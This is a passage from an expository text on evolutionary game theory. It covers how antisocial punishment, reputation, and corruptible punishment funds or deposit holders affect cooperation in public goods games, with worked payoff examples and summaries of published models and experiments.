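Non-participants did most of the fining of contributors. In a group of five with a multiplier of 3 and a contribution of 1, two contributors normally earn 2 each when the other three people stay out for a safe payoff of 1. But if each non-participant fines each contributor 1, the contributors end up with −1. The non-participants pay a fee of 0.3 for each fine and keep 0.4, so contributors can't spread. Defectors can also protect themselves from non-participants by fining them, and the cycle that gave contributors a chance to spread stops wherever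 punishers are established.

Cooperation did well mainly when punishment was weak. Where people cooperated more than 65 percent of the time, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all the payoff settings. Weak fines can't protect defectors or non-participants, so cooperation can succeed when the public good is productive.

Rand and Nowak found in an online experiment that people who chose to stay out of an optional game punished high contributors more when they later had to play a compulsory one. This fits the model, but it does not show that people who are free to leave would punish those who stay. The assumption that non-participants can punish contributors matters, because Julián García and Arne Traulsen found in 2012 that selection favours cooperation again if defectors can fine contributors but non-participants can't.

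Christian Hilbe and Traulsen argued the same year, in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, antisocial punishment or spite*, that the result depends on anonymity. If players can learn how others respond to defection, punishment becomes a warning, and its value depends on whom a player punishes. In the five-player mutual aid game, a player whose reputation persuades the other four to contribute receives 3, while a player known for fining contributors leads them to defect and receives nothing. In Hilbe and Traulsen's model, cooperation and punishment spread even when they start out rare, and players fine only defectors.

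Visible punishment funds work in a similar way, which is why cooperation survived in García and Traulsen's model even though players could also finance funds that fined contributors.

In *Second-order free-riding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc found a defence that doesn't depend on reputation. They placed contributors and defectors on a grid, with some of each willing to fine the other side. Defectors who fine contributors pay a fee that ordinary defectors avoid, so ordinary defectors are second-order free riders on antisocial punishment. When punishing is relatively expensive, ordinary defectors form a layer around the contributors who punish and shield them from the antisocial punishers. These contributors then win because they can beat ordinary defectors. Antisocial punishment survives when fees are low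 relative to fines and the public good is too unproductive to sustain cooperation without punishment.

Free riders who also penalise punishers are harder to overcome. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, models people who defend democratic institutions, people who disrupt them, and a public that excuses the disruptors but objects to those who confront them. Defenders beat disruptors in a direct contest, but the public displaces the defenders, and disruptors then return by exploiting the public. Under other payoffs, the public and the disruptors coexist and eliminate the defenders. No study has directly tested the model's assumption that the same people excuse disruption and penalise confrontation.

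### Who controls the fund?

A punishment fund lets whoever runs it, rather than individual players, decide whom to fine, and that person can choose to fine cooperators. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the five-player game, four payments of 0.5 produce a fine of 4. Suppose the person in charge fines contributors and anyone who doesn't pay into the fund, but spares defectors who pay. Everybody then pays and nobody contributes, so each player loses 0.5 a round. They would be better off without the fund, but a player who stops paying saves 0.5 and is fined 4. To escape this, at least four of the five would have to stop at once.

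Punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, so the rule being enforced could just as well demand a harmful custom. A punishment fund stabilises behaviour especially firmly because it also punishes people who stop supporting it. The best protection is being able to opt out. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, students could stay out and earn 0.5, which is better than losing 0.5. That advantage would disappear if the fund also fined people who left.

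Bribery undermines punishment without any change in the rules. With four honest payers, a player who neither contributes nor pays saves 1.5 but faces a fine of 4. If the enforcer accepts a bribe of 1 to overlook this, the cheat gains 0.5. Raising the fine doesn't help, because the cheat pays the bribe instead.

Suppose the enforcer lives on the payments and, like Kessinger and Plotkin's judges, loses a round's pay if caught taking a bribe. With four payers, the pay is 2, so the chance of being caught must exceed 75 percent to make a bribe of 1.5 unattractive. With 100 payers, the pay is 50 and the chance need only exceed 3 percent. The larger pay protects a large group against one cheat, but not against many who bribe the enforcer together.

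Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and two co-authors tested bribery in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (2017). Players in a public goods game could bribe the leader who had the power to punish them. Allowing bribes reduced contributions to the public good by 25 percent. Giving the leader more power to punish reduced them further, though it usually increases them when the enforcer is honest. Making leaders' conduct public helped in some conditions but made things worse when the leader was weak and the public good was not very productive.

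Sherief Abdallah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model in *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (2014). Central punishment stopped sustaining cooperation once some players could bribe the authority. A weaker authority did better, because it left room for peer punishment to restore cooperation. It is therefore a drawback that the fund in the 2010 model displaces peer punishers, because they would be the people best placed to resist a corrupt fund.

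Punitive deposits have the same weakness. A committer who fines cooperators should forfeit the deposit, but the holder decides what counts as a broken promise. The holder can also steal deposits. In Sasaki and colleagues' example, the deposit is 4. If the holder keeps two in every five deposits from people who have done nothing wrong, each committer loses an average of 1.6 a round, most of the 2 gained from cooperation. Refusing to make a deposit is still worse, because it leads to a fine of 3. Committers also remain willing to impose that fine, since punishing gives them a 60 percent chance of recovering the 4. A dishonest holder can therefore take most of the gains from cooperation before anyone has reason to stop making deposits.

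One safeguard is to let the group vote on who can be punished. According to Cinyabuguma and colleagues, Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman had groups of four vote on whether members could fine low, average or high contributors. In 160 votes, no group had a majority for allowing fines on high contributors. Groups that allowed fines only on low contributors tended to contribute and earn more, and others copied them. A majority can outvote a few vengeful members, but it might allow fines on high contributors where antisocial punishment is as common as it was in Muscat or Athens.
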